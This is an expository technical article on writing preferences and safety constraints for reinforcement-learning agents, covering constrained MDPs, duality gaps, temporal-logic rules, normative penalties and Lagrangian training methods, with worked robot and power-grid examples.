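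Abel and colleagues tested the reward calculation on a grid with a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They listed two very cautious policies as acceptable. An agent trained on the calculated reward learned one of them, while an agent trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire behaved slightly differently.

The designer has to know the environment and list the acceptable policies, which is far more than most designers can do for a robot. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

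### Fast a quarter of the time

A limit on average cost can be impossible to express as a Markov reward, even when there is only one choice to make. The delivery robot is an example if we remove its medium speed. Driving fast gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, driving slowly gives no reward and has no cost, and the average cost per step may be at most 0.25. If the robot drives fast for a share *p* of its steps, its average reward and average cost are both *p*, so the best it can do within the limit is to drive fast a quarter of the time.

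With a penalty weight *w*, the average score is *p*(1 − *w*):

| Weight | Score for a fast step | Score for a slow step | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | always fast |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | all policies tie |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | always slow |

Always driving fast uses four times the budget, and always driving slowly uses none of it. If both speeds give the same reward, the robot has no reason to drive fast a quarter of the time rather than any other share. Other changes to the reward don't help. If driving fast gives reward *f*, driving slowly gives *s*, and *p* is the share of time spent driving fast, the average reward is *s* + *p*(*f* − *s*). This is a straight line in *p*, so it is either highest at one end or the same everywhere.

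*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens more widely. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a problem with limits on averages often needs a policy that chooses partly at random.

Their own example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a central one. From the centre it can go to either outer region, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the centre. The robot can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options. If it instead receives a bonus for time in each outer region, it either returns to the centre as often as it can or stays in one outer region forever, unless the bonuses are exactly balanced and every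 policy scores the same.

A designer can avoid the difficulty by stating the budget as a constraint. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected costs stay within set limits. For the delivery robot, the answer is a quarter. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, rate constrained goals as more expressive than Markov rewards. They rate goals that take account of risk the same way, whereas Silver and colleagues had said a single reward can represent such goals.

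The loss depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.01, always driving slowly gives up only 0.01 of reward per step, so for a limit that the robot should almost never break, a large fixed penalty does nearly as well as a constraint. The loss also depends on how reward trades off against cost. Suppose the robot can choose any speed *v* between 0 and 1, earns 2*v* − *v*² and incurs a cost of *v*. Each increase in speed now adds less reward than the one before, and a weight of 1.5 on the cost makes a steady speed of 0.25 the best choice.

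### Zero duality gap

A theorem from 2019 seems to contradict the driving example. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a constrained problem has the same optimal value as a penalised one with the right weight. For a budget *d*, define

$$D(w)=\max_{\pi}\left[J(\pi)-w\left(C(\pi)-d\right)\right]$$

For a policy within the budget, *C*(π) − *d* is zero or negative, so the extra term never lowers its score. *D*(*w*) is therefore at least as high as the best return available within the budget. The *dual problem* is to find the weight that minimises *D*(*w*), and the *duality gap* is the difference between that minimum and the best return within the budget. Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit.

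The delivery robot meets both conditions. In averages per step, *D*(*w*) = 0.25*w* + max(1 − *w*, 0). This is 1 at a weight of 0, falls to its minimum of 0.25 at a weight of 1, and rises to 0.5 at a weight of 2. The robot also earns 0.25 by driving fast a quarter of the time, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

But the theorem is about the value of the best policy, and the weight that attains this value may not single out the policy. At a weight of 1, always driving fast scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and always driving slowly scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every solution of the constrained problem is optimal at the best weight, but other policies can be optimal there too, and for this robot all of them are. The earlier paper, by the same four researchers, describes the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, which is true of the optimal value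 but not always of the policy.

The proof helps explain what goes wrong. For any two policies, there is a third whose discounted visits to each state and action are a blend of theirs, in any chosen proportion. Its return and cost are the same blend, so a graph of the best return against the budget can be straight or flatten out, but can't get steeper. The right weight for a budget is the slope of the graph at that point. For the delivery robot, the graph is a straight line with slope 1, so budgets of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same right weight, and the budget can't be worked out from the weight.

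The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ means multiplying by 100. They acknowledge that many networks used in practice output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they can't approximate every policy.

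Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive under uncertain dynamics but disappears without the uncertainty.

### Adding memory

Both failures disappear if the state includes enough of the agent's history. If the warehouse robot's state includes the side it used in the first corridor, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for using the same side in the second. If the delivery robot's state includes the number of steps since it last drove fast, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for a fast step after at least three slow ones and −1 for a fast step any sooner. The best policy then drives fast on every fourth step. Both rewards are Markov in the enlarged state.

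*Reward machines* organise this kind of memory into a small set of modes that record what has happened so far and determine the next reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms work. In a mining example, the machine gives a reward of 1 or 1.1 depending on whether the agent earlier collected gold or platinum. Standard reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, and the paper extends them to do so.

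Memory makes the problem larger. Tracking a budget of 25 breaches takes 27 values (0 to 25, plus "over budget"), so the agent has up to 27 times as many states. Three such budgets multiply the number of states by up to 19,683. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each state, but it still has to learn how to act with different amounts of budget left.

The designer must also decide what happens when the budget runs out. Sootla and colleagues set the reward to minus infinity from then on, to try to keep practically every run within budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks the budget in a similar way but uses a bounded penalty. This keeps the agent's estimates of future reward bounded, and the paper's limits on both the reward lost during learning and the total violation depend on this.

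Memory alone may not be enough. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared an agent that only tracked its accumulated cost with one that also faced a penalty. In a grid world, only the second agent performed well while staying within the cost limit. In a simulated highway task, tracking alone produced a safe but overcautious driver, and adding the penalty corrected the excess caution.

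### Changing the weight while the agent runs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the penalty weight itself as the memory. They first train one policy that takes the weight as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for each value. After training, the weight keeps changing as the agent acts. It rises when the agent overspends its budget and falls when it underspends:

$$w\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;w+\eta\,(c-0.25)\right)$$

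Here *c* is the cost of the latest step and η sets how fast the weight changes. The delivery robot drives fast while the weight is below 1 and slowly otherwise. With η = 1 and a starting weight of 0, it drives fast twice, which raises the weight to 0.75 and then 1.5. Three slow steps bring the weight down to 1.25, 1 and 0.75, and the robot drives fast again. From then on it repeats one fast step and three slow ones, and its average cost settles at 0.25. If the weight stopped changing at any point, the policy the robot was following would not solve the problem.

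Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, under conditions like those for zero duality gap plus one on how well short stretches of behaviour represent the long run. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most η*B*²/2, where *B* is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its target. For the delivery robot *B* is 0.75, so with η = 1 the bound is 0.28, which is useless because it exceeds the best average reward of 0.25. With η = 0.01 the bound is 0.003, but the weight then changes so slowly that the robot drives fast for its first 134 steps.

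In a simulation, an agent learned to divide its time among four regions, with minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 test runs met the four requirements, but each run lasted 200,000 steps. An average over that many steps gives little assurance to someone who meets the robot during its first 134 steps. Unlike a fixed policy, the method also needs a reliable measurement of cost after deployment.

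### Which preferences fit a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) looked for the exact conditions under which a preference can be expressed as a Markov reward. As Abel and Ho restate the result, a preference between policies must satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, roughly requires that putting the same first step in front of two futures doesn't change which one is preferred and only scales the difference between them by the discount factor.

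The warehouse robot's consistency rule breaks the fifth axiom because the robot's first step reverses which later step is better. Passing on the left in the second corridor is better than passing on the right if the robot passed on the left in the first corridor, and worse if it passed on the right.

The delivery robot's budget violates one of the four classic axioms, *independence*. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Always driving slowly is better than always driving fast, because always driving fast exceeds the budget. But when each is mixed with 75% slow driving, the first is still always slow, while the second is fast a quarter of the time, which is within the budget and earns more, so the second is now better.

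An absolute ban violates *continuity*, another of the four axioms. Continuity requires accepting some small enough chance of breaking the ban in exchange for a better result, and someone who means "never" rejects every such chance. A large penalty can still enforce the ban in a finite problem, because the designer only needs the best policy to obey it. Among the other policies, the penalty may still rank one with a tiny chance of breaking the ban above a safe one that does the task badly.

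## How is a preference written so that a machine can check it?

Designers can also write a preference as a rule separate from the reward, which a program can test. "Do not exceed the speed limit" can be written as a limit on a cost, a condition on the neural network, a formula about events over time, or a ranked norm. The same run can satisfy one version and break another. Most of the examples below use the running robot, with a limit of 2 metres per second and episodes of 1,000 steps.

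### A cost and a threshold

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function *C*<sub>k</sub> and a threshold *d*<sub>k</sub> for each preference to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Roy and colleagues define the expected total of a cost in the same way as the expected return:

$$J_{C_k}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}C_k(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With *K* preferences, the problem is to find the policy that solves

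$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K$$

A policy that stays within every threshold is *feasible*. The return ranks only feasible policies, so a robot that speeds too often can't make up for it with a higher return.

The cost doesn't have to be 0 or 1. For the speed limit, it could be the number of metres per second above the limit, but then the threshold is harder to interpret. A total of 25 could come from 250 steps at 2.1 metres per second or from 25 steps at 3.

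Some preferences really are about totals. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. It doesn't matter which stretch of road used the energy. A speed limit normally applies at every moment, so a limit on the total number of breaches already weakens it. The stricter version is an *instantaneous* constraint, which the robot must satisfy at each step:

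$$v_t\le 2\quad\text{for every }t$$

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates this form with planetary exploration and healthcare, where researchers want the agent to obey the rule even while it is learning.

A program can check the robot's current speed against the limit with a single comparison. It is harder to check whether a set of torques will take the robot over the limit at the next step, because there may be no accurate formula for the answer. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls such a constraint implicit, and the designer has to train a model to predict whether an action satisfies it.

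### What a threshold of 25 allows

With a cost of 0 or 1, a designer can turn the threshold into a permitted rate. Roy and colleagues divide it by the total weight of all the steps:

$$\tilde d_k=\frac{d_k}{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}}$$

Without discounting, each step has a weight of 1, so the common threshold of 25 allows speeding in up to 25 of 1,000 steps, or 2.5%. That is 1.25 seconds of a 50-second HalfCheetah run, or 0.2 seconds of an 8-second Hopper run, since Hopper's steps are shorter.

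Discounting changes this a great deal. In the popular formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe, costs have their own discount factor below 1. At 0.99, the weights add to about 100, so a threshold of 25 lets the robot speed on steps that carry about a quarter of the total weight. Later steps count for less, so the robot could obey the speed limit for 138 steps, speed for the remaining 862, and still have a discounted cost just under 25. Roy and colleagues avoid this by weighting every step in a batch equally when they average the cost.

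A designer can easily specify how often a behaviour should occur. If a game character must look at a marker 90% of the time, the cost is 1 whenever it looks away and 0 otherwise, and the threshold for the average cost is 0.1. To require the opposite behaviour, the designer swaps the 1 and the 0. Roy and colleagues point out that this avoids the kind of bonus that can lead an agent to delay finishing.

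An average breach rate does not show how the breaches are spread across episodes. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) therefore treats a high average probability of being in a safe state as necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout an episode.

A limit on the total cost controls how many episodes contain a breach only if the threshold is much smaller than 25. Mestres and colleagues build such a threshold into the cost, using δ for the largest share of episodes that may contain a breach. In an episode of 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/1,000, each safe step costs −δ/1,000, and the expected total must be zero or less. If δ is 0.05, episodes may average at most 0.05 unsafe steps, which is 500 times stricter than the threshold of 25.

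This calculation assumes no discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, a breach at the last step counts about 0.00004 times as much as a breach at the first. Mestres and colleagues give a correction that still guarantees the limit by using a more conservative constraint. In this example, it lowers the permitted discounted total from about 0.005 to about 0.000002.

### A condition on the network

A policy network is a function from states to actions, so a designer can write a rule about the function itself. For a region of states *X* and a set of acceptable actions *Y*, the rule is

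$$\pi(s)\in Y\quad\text{for every }s\in X$$

Suppose a cart chooses its acceleration *a* ten times a second, up to 1 metre per second squared in either direction. Its speed can then change by at most 0.1 metres per second in a step. The designer can write the speed limit as "if the speed is between 1.9 and 2, don't accelerate":

$$1.9\le v\le 2\;\Rightarrow\;a\le 0$$

The cart doesn't speed up when its speed is above 1.9, and from any lower speed even full acceleration can't take it past the limit of 2. A cart that starts within the limit therefore never exceeds it.

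This rule covers every state in the region, including states that no test run has reached, and checking it doesn't require interpreting averages or episodes. However, it guarantees the speed limit only if the designer is right about how the cart moves. On a steep enough slope, the cart could obey the rule and still exceed 2 metres per second. The rule is also stricter than necessary, since a cart at 1.95 metres per second could accelerate at 0.3 and reach only 1.98.

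For HalfCheetah, the designer would have to work out which combinations of six torques stop the robot from speeding up, given the positions and velocities of its joints. The designer can't write a simple list of safe torques, because the effect of a torque depends on the robot's posture and which foot is on the ground. Nor can the designer write rules about the past unless the network's input includes some record of it.

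The *violation rate* is the share of the region in which a network breaks the condition. A cart that accelerates between 1.9 and 1.91, and nowhere else in the region, has a violation rate of 10%. The rate doesn't take account of how often the agent visits each state, so it is 10% whether the cart spends nearly all its time between 1.9 and 1.91 or never goes there. Marzari and colleagues use formal verification, which relies on proof rather than test runs, to measure how far their agents keep to a preference.

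### Rules about sequences

Temporal logic can express rules about the order and timing of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to ordinary true-or-false logic. **G** ("globally") means that a statement is true at every step from now on, **F** ("finally") that it is true now or at some later step, and **X** that it is true at the next step. The speed limit is written **G**(*v* ≤ 2), and "reach the finish line" is written **F**(*finish*).

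Let *o* mean that a power line is overloaded. "An overload must end within two steps" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\left(o\rightarrow(\mathbf{X}\neg o\,\vee\,\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\neg o)\right)$$

Here → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". If the line is overloaded at any step, it must be clear at the next step or the one after, so three overloaded steps in a row break the rule.

The same formula works for speeding, with *o* meaning that the robot is over the limit. The table compares this formula with a threshold of 25 and an outright ban, each applied to a single run of 1,000 steps.

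| Steps over the limit | At most 25 | None | Each breach ends within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all separate | obeys | breaks | obeys |
| 20 in a row | obeys | breaks | breaks |
| 100, all separate | breaks | breaks | obeys |

To check the two-step rule, a program only has to count how many steps in a row have been over the limit. Such a program is a small *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of modes that changes mode as events occur. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) use the fact that every formula about finite runs has an equivalent automaton. Adding the automaton's mode to the agent's state gives the agent the kind of memory that the warehouse robot needed. In the worst case, the automaton can be enormous even for a fairly short formula, but Neufeld and colleagues expect it to stay manageable for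 most norms.

The formula does not measure the size of a breach unless the designer writes that in. It also does not specify what to do when no policy is certain to satisfy it. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines safe learning as finding an optimal policy that satisfies a formula, for some formal notion of "satisfies". One option is to rank policies by their probability of satisfying the formula, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does to compare formalisms.

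Ranking robots by their probability of satisfying a formula can reverse their ranking by cost. Suppose one robot speeds for a single step in 20% of its episodes, while another speeds for all 1,000 steps in 10% of them. The second robot satisfies **G**(*v* ≤ 2) with probability 90%, and the first with probability 80%. But if each speeding step has a cost of 1, the second robot's average cost is 100 and the first's is 0.2. Most people would prefer the first robot, so cost is the better measure in this case.

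### A ten-minute rule checked every five minutes

Real power lines heat up continuously, whereas a controller sees them only at intervals. Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications*, show how to write a rule for the readings that guarantees the rule for the actual line. The original rule is that no line may stay overloaded for more than κ minutes. In metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators, it is

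$$\mathbf{G}\left(o\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,\kappa]}\neg o\right)$$

In the case study, κ is 10 minutes and the controller reads the grid every 5 minutes. The two-step formula above is too weak here, even though two steps last 10 minutes. Suppose a line is clear at minute 0, overloaded at minutes 5 and 10, and clear at minute 15. These readings satisfy the formula, but the overload could have lasted almost 15 minutes, from just after minute 0 to just before minute 15.

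If Δ is the time between readings, an overload that is gone *j* readings after it first appears could have lasted almost (*j* + 1)Δ minutes. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow one reading fewer:

$$\mathbf{G}\left(o\rightarrow\bigvee_{j=0}^{\lfloor\kappa/\Delta\rfloor-1}\mathbf{X}^{j}\neg o\right)$$

The large ∨ means that at least one of the listed statements must be true, and **X**<sup>j</sup> means "*j* steps later". With readings every 5 minutes, the formula reduces to **G**(*o* → **X**¬*o*), which means that an overload in one reading must be gone by the next. Any run whose readings satisfy this formula also obeys the ten-minute rule.

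A controller can obey the ten-minute rule and still break the stronger one. An overload from minute 4 to minute 11 lasts only seven minutes, but it breaks the stronger rule because it appears in the readings at minutes 5 and 10. Cheng and colleagues estimated from simulations that their learned controller satisfied the stronger rule with probability 0.8912. The probability of obeying the ten-minute rule is therefore at least that high, subject to the error in the estimate. The remaining 11% could include both violations of the ten-minute rule and shorter overloads that spanned two readings.

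Their rule against blackouts needs no such change, but it does assume that every blackout lasts longer than the gap between readings. They write the rule as "never a blackout" at each reading, so a shorter blackout could fall between two readings and be missed.

A speed limit raises the same problem. Suppose the limit is 2 metres per second, a robot's speed can change by at most 1 metre per second each second, and a sensor reads the speed ten times a second. Between two readings of exactly 2 metres per second, the robot could reach 2.05 and slow down again. Requiring every reading to be at most 1.95 would keep the robot within the limit between readings too.

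### Norms that conflict

A real task may involve many rules. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, put the number for realistic self-driving at more than 200. They sort requirements into safety, target and comfort, in decreasing order of importance, and write them with short keywords. "Ensure *v* ≤ 2" is a safety requirement, and one breach makes the run a failure. "Encourage *v* ≤ 2" is a comfort requirement, which asks the agent to keep to the speed limit as often as possible, but exceeding it never makes the run fail.

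Laws and social norms also include rules about what to do after breaking another rule. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives an example from driving. A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind gets closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. A formula such as **G**(*gap* ≥ 10) requires the gap to be at least 10 metres throughout the run, so once the gap falls below that, the run violates the formula whatever the car does next. The formula therefore does not distinguish a car that then slows down from one that doesn't.

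Neufeld and colleagues write a formula for each way of breaking a norm and attach a penalty to it. For a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour in cities, the violation is written as **F**(*city* ∧ *v* > 50), where ∧ means "and". An automaton detects each violation and then resets, so that a repeated violation brings another penalty. They call the set of formulas and penalties a *normative restraining bolt*, after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*.

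The original restraining bolt, by De Giacomo and colleagues, rewarded the agent for satisfying a logical formula. This can encourage the agent to stall, because a formula such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians there. A car could therefore keep collecting the reward by driving around an empty district. According to AIhub, in some situations an agent will either stall like this or ignore the norm, whatever the size of the reward.

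The 2025 paper also ranks the norms and computes the penalties from that ranking. In one test, a simulated merchant has to reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The only road to the market crosses a dangerous area. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the norm about avoiding danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and went around another, even though the route through the second area had more resources to collect.

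The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm had the larger penalty. This can happen because a penalty depends on what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, as well as on the norm's rank. Someone choosing penalties by hand could easily get this wrong.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties minimises the expected number of violations of the top-ranked norm, giving later violations less weight. Among the policies that do this, it also minimises violations of the second norm, counted the same way, and so on down the ranking. If the norms don't conflict, one policy can minimise the violations of all of them at once.

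The lowest possible number can be above zero, as it is for the merchant's trip through the dangerous area. The proof is also about optimal policies, and training may not find one. Computing the two penalties for this small map took about two and a half hours, and that time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

A strict ranking of norms can also produce useless behaviour. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, describe a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always carries some risk of one, so the car stays parked. They loosen the ranking so that a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight decline on a higher one, and they search for suitable penalties by training and testing agents.

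They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man with two conflicting norms. The more important one required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and the other forbade eating ghosts at all. Agents trained with PPO broke the more important norm in about 4% of games. They ate an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the minimum of one needed to obey it, compared with 3.6 when trained without any norms. But agents trained with deep Q-networks, another standard algorithm, broke the more important norm in 41% of games under the same penalties. Even when a specification is written correctly, a designer can therefore infer little from it about what a particular agent will do.

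### Mistakes in the specification

A program can check a rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong, for example because its threshold is based on what an agent does. Roy and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2020) first trained PPO without constraints to see how much cost it incurred, then chose thresholds in a suitable range. Like the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium, such thresholds are reasonable for comparing algorithms but aren't based on what is dangerous. A better algorithm would also produce a different threshold for the same robot. Expressing the threshold as a permitted rate makes it easier to understand, but someone still has to decide why 1% is acceptable and 2% is not.

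Designers also leave conditions out. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that people may not mention an outcome, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because they believe it is impossible. The running robot's rules could have a similar gap. If the cost measures only forward speed, a robot that learns to run sideways at 3 metres per second incurs no cost.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also describe a person who wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but who confuses which switch does what. They prove that no reward this person would consider correct can produce the result the person wants. The person's wish to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one is still right. This favours rules about outcomes over rules about actions (which include conditions on a network's output), because a rule about actions repeats any mistake the designer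 makes about what those actions do. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often designers make such mistakes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people fail to notice bad specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45% of the time, which is no better than guessing if the choice was simply between valid and invalid. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones. Participants who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. The study used a single simple game, but it gives little reason to expect people to do better with 200 driving rules.

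Finally, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Berducci and Grosu describe a cart that must carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle to reach a target. The pole has to tilt to pass underneath. If the obstacle is too large, the cart may have no way to get past without dropping the pole. Whether the rules conflict can therefore depend on the size of the obstacle, so a designer can't always find the conflict by reading the rules.

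Roy and colleagues tested how an impossible rule affects training by requiring a game character never to touch the ground. Their method keeps raising a rule's penalty weight while the agent breaks it, so the weight grew until learning broke down and performance collapsed. Keeping the weights within a fixed range prevented the collapse.

A training failure can also look like a conflict between rules. When Roy and colleagues imposed five rules that could all be satisfied together, the agent learned to obey them but never reached its goal. After they added a sixth rule, that the agent must reach the goal in 99% of episodes, it met all six.

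## How can training be made to respect a preference?

Once a designer has written a preference as a cost and a threshold, training has to find a policy that keeps the cost within the threshold. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach and adjust its size as training goes on. This often brings the average cost within the threshold eventually, but agents can violate the preference a great deal before then, and there is no proof that the finished policy will satisfy it.

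### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method trains the agent on the penalised objective used earlier to define the duality gap. For a single preference with threshold *d*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the amount of reward the agent loses for each unit of cost. As Roy and colleagues describe it, training alternates between two updates. The policy update changes the policy to raise 𝓛 while λ stays fixed. Any ordinary algorithm can do this by training on the reward *R* − λ*C*, because the remaining term, λ*d*, doesn't depend on the policy. The multiplier update is

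$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)\right)$$

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. It can't go below zero, since a negative multiplier would pay the agent for breaches.

Take the running robot with a limit of 2 metres per second and a threshold of 25 speeding steps in an episode of 1,000. Jogging earns 0.19 per step and sprinting earns 0.30, so each step of sprinting gains 0.11. Suppose the robot sprints for *C* steps per episode and jogs for the rest. Let each policy update change *C* by 2,000 × (0.11 − λ), and let each multiplier update change λ by 0.0002 × (*C* − 25). Neither number changes when *C* is 25 and λ is 0.11, so this is where training should settle. It starts with *C* at 525 and λ at 0, and every update uses the values in the row above it:

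| Updates so far | Speeding steps per episode | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 525 | 0 |
| 1 | 745 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 765 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 497 | 0.392 |

In update 1 there is no penalty yet, so the robot speeds for 220 more steps, and the excess of 500 steps raises the multiplier to 0.1. That is still slightly less than the robot gains from speeding, so in update 2 it speeds for another 20 steps. By update 3 the multiplier is 0.244, which is more than that gain, so the robot speeds for 268 fewer steps. The multiplier still goes up again because the number of speeding steps is far above 25.

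The multiplier lags because it is a running total of past excess, which takes time to build up. It overshoots because it keeps rising until the cost is back within the threshold, even after it is large enough to bring it there. After update 4, the robot has stopped speeding and the multiplier is 0.486, more than four times the right value. It then falls by only 0.005 per update, since a robot that never speeds is just 25 steps under the threshold. The multiplier takes 76 updates to drop below 0.11, and during that time the robot never speeds, although some speeding is allowed. The robot then starts speeding again and reaches about 88 speeding steps per episode before the multiplier rises enough to reduce the speeding.

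A smaller η would reduce the overshoot, but the robot would then speed for longer before the penalty took effect. The swings are unusually bad here because every extra step of speeding gains the same amount. If the gain shrank as the robot sped more, the swings would die away sooner.

Old data can make the lag worse. Roy and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. In preliminary experiments, they updated the multipliers very often on large samples of data, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy, and the multipliers overshot significantly. They settled on updating the multipliers every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps.

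### Two earlier remedies

In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed setting the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Let *e* be the latest excess cost, *J*<sub>C</sub> − *d*, and let *I* be the running total of past excesses, which may not go below zero. The multiplier is then

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;K_I I+K_P e+K_D\max(0,\;e-e_{\text{previous}})\right)$$

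The ordinary Lagrangian update uses only the integral term, *K*<sub>I</sub>*I*. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term adds a penalty while the cost is rising, even if it is still below the threshold.

In the example above, adding a proportional term with *K*<sub>P</sub> = 0.0006 changes the speeding steps after the first three updates to 745, 165 and 0. The multiplier goes to 0.400, then 0.676, and falls back to 0.356 as soon as the speeding subsides. The robot then goes 31 updates without speeding, compared with 77 before the term was added. The drawback is that the designer must choose three constants instead of one.

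Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates at each update how a small change to the policy would affect the return and the cost, without keeping a running total. It considers only policies that are within a set distance of the current one and whose predicted cost is within the threshold, and picks the one with the highest predicted return.

Suppose the current cost is 20 and the threshold is 25. A change that adds 12 to the return and 8 to the cost would raise the cost to 28, so CPO rejects it in favour of one that adds 7 to the return and 4 to the cost. If the current cost is 60 and no permitted change can lower it by more than 15, CPO reduces the cost regardless of the return, first to 45 and then to 30. From 30, a permitted change can bring the cost to 25 or less, so CPO again picks the change with the highest predicted return among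 those that do so.

These predictions are approximations from a limited number of episodes, so the real cost can exceed the threshold after an update that looked safe. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the excess, but that limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

### How the remedies compare

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) compared eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as deciding when to switch power stations on and off, when to service compressors and how to blend materials. A conventional solver can find the best answer to these problems, so they could measure how far each agent fell short of it. They counted a problem as solved to reasonable optimality if the reward was within 35% of the best and the cost was below 25.

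At least one algorithm managed this for stock control, compressor maintenance, power stations and grid batteries. None did for blending or for two production scheduling problems. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that in such problems a slight change of action can set off a different sequence of tasks and suddenly break a limit. The cost then jumps from one update to the next, and so does the multiplier.

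| Algorithm | Problems with cost within 25 | Problems where no rival had both more reward and less cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 5 | 7 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 2 | 4 |
| SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier | 1 | 3 |

TRPO with an ordinary multiplier performed best overall. Like CPO, it limits how far each update can move the policy, so that limit may matter more than how an algorithm handles the constraint. PID control brought no visible benefit, though a difference of one problem is too small to be evidence against it. Even the best algorithm stayed within the cost limit on only five problems.

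### Many rules at once

With several preferences, each one has its own multiplier. To stop any one multiplier from growing without limit, as it did in their test with the impossible rule, Roy and colleagues make all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k$$

Training now adjusts the numbers *z*<sub>k</sub> instead of the multipliers, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed number that stands in for the main reward. One rule can still outweigh everything else, but the total of the multipliers no longer grows. Training with normalised multipliers stayed stable in the test, where the rule was impossible to follow for the first 7.5 million steps and achievable for the last 2.5 million.

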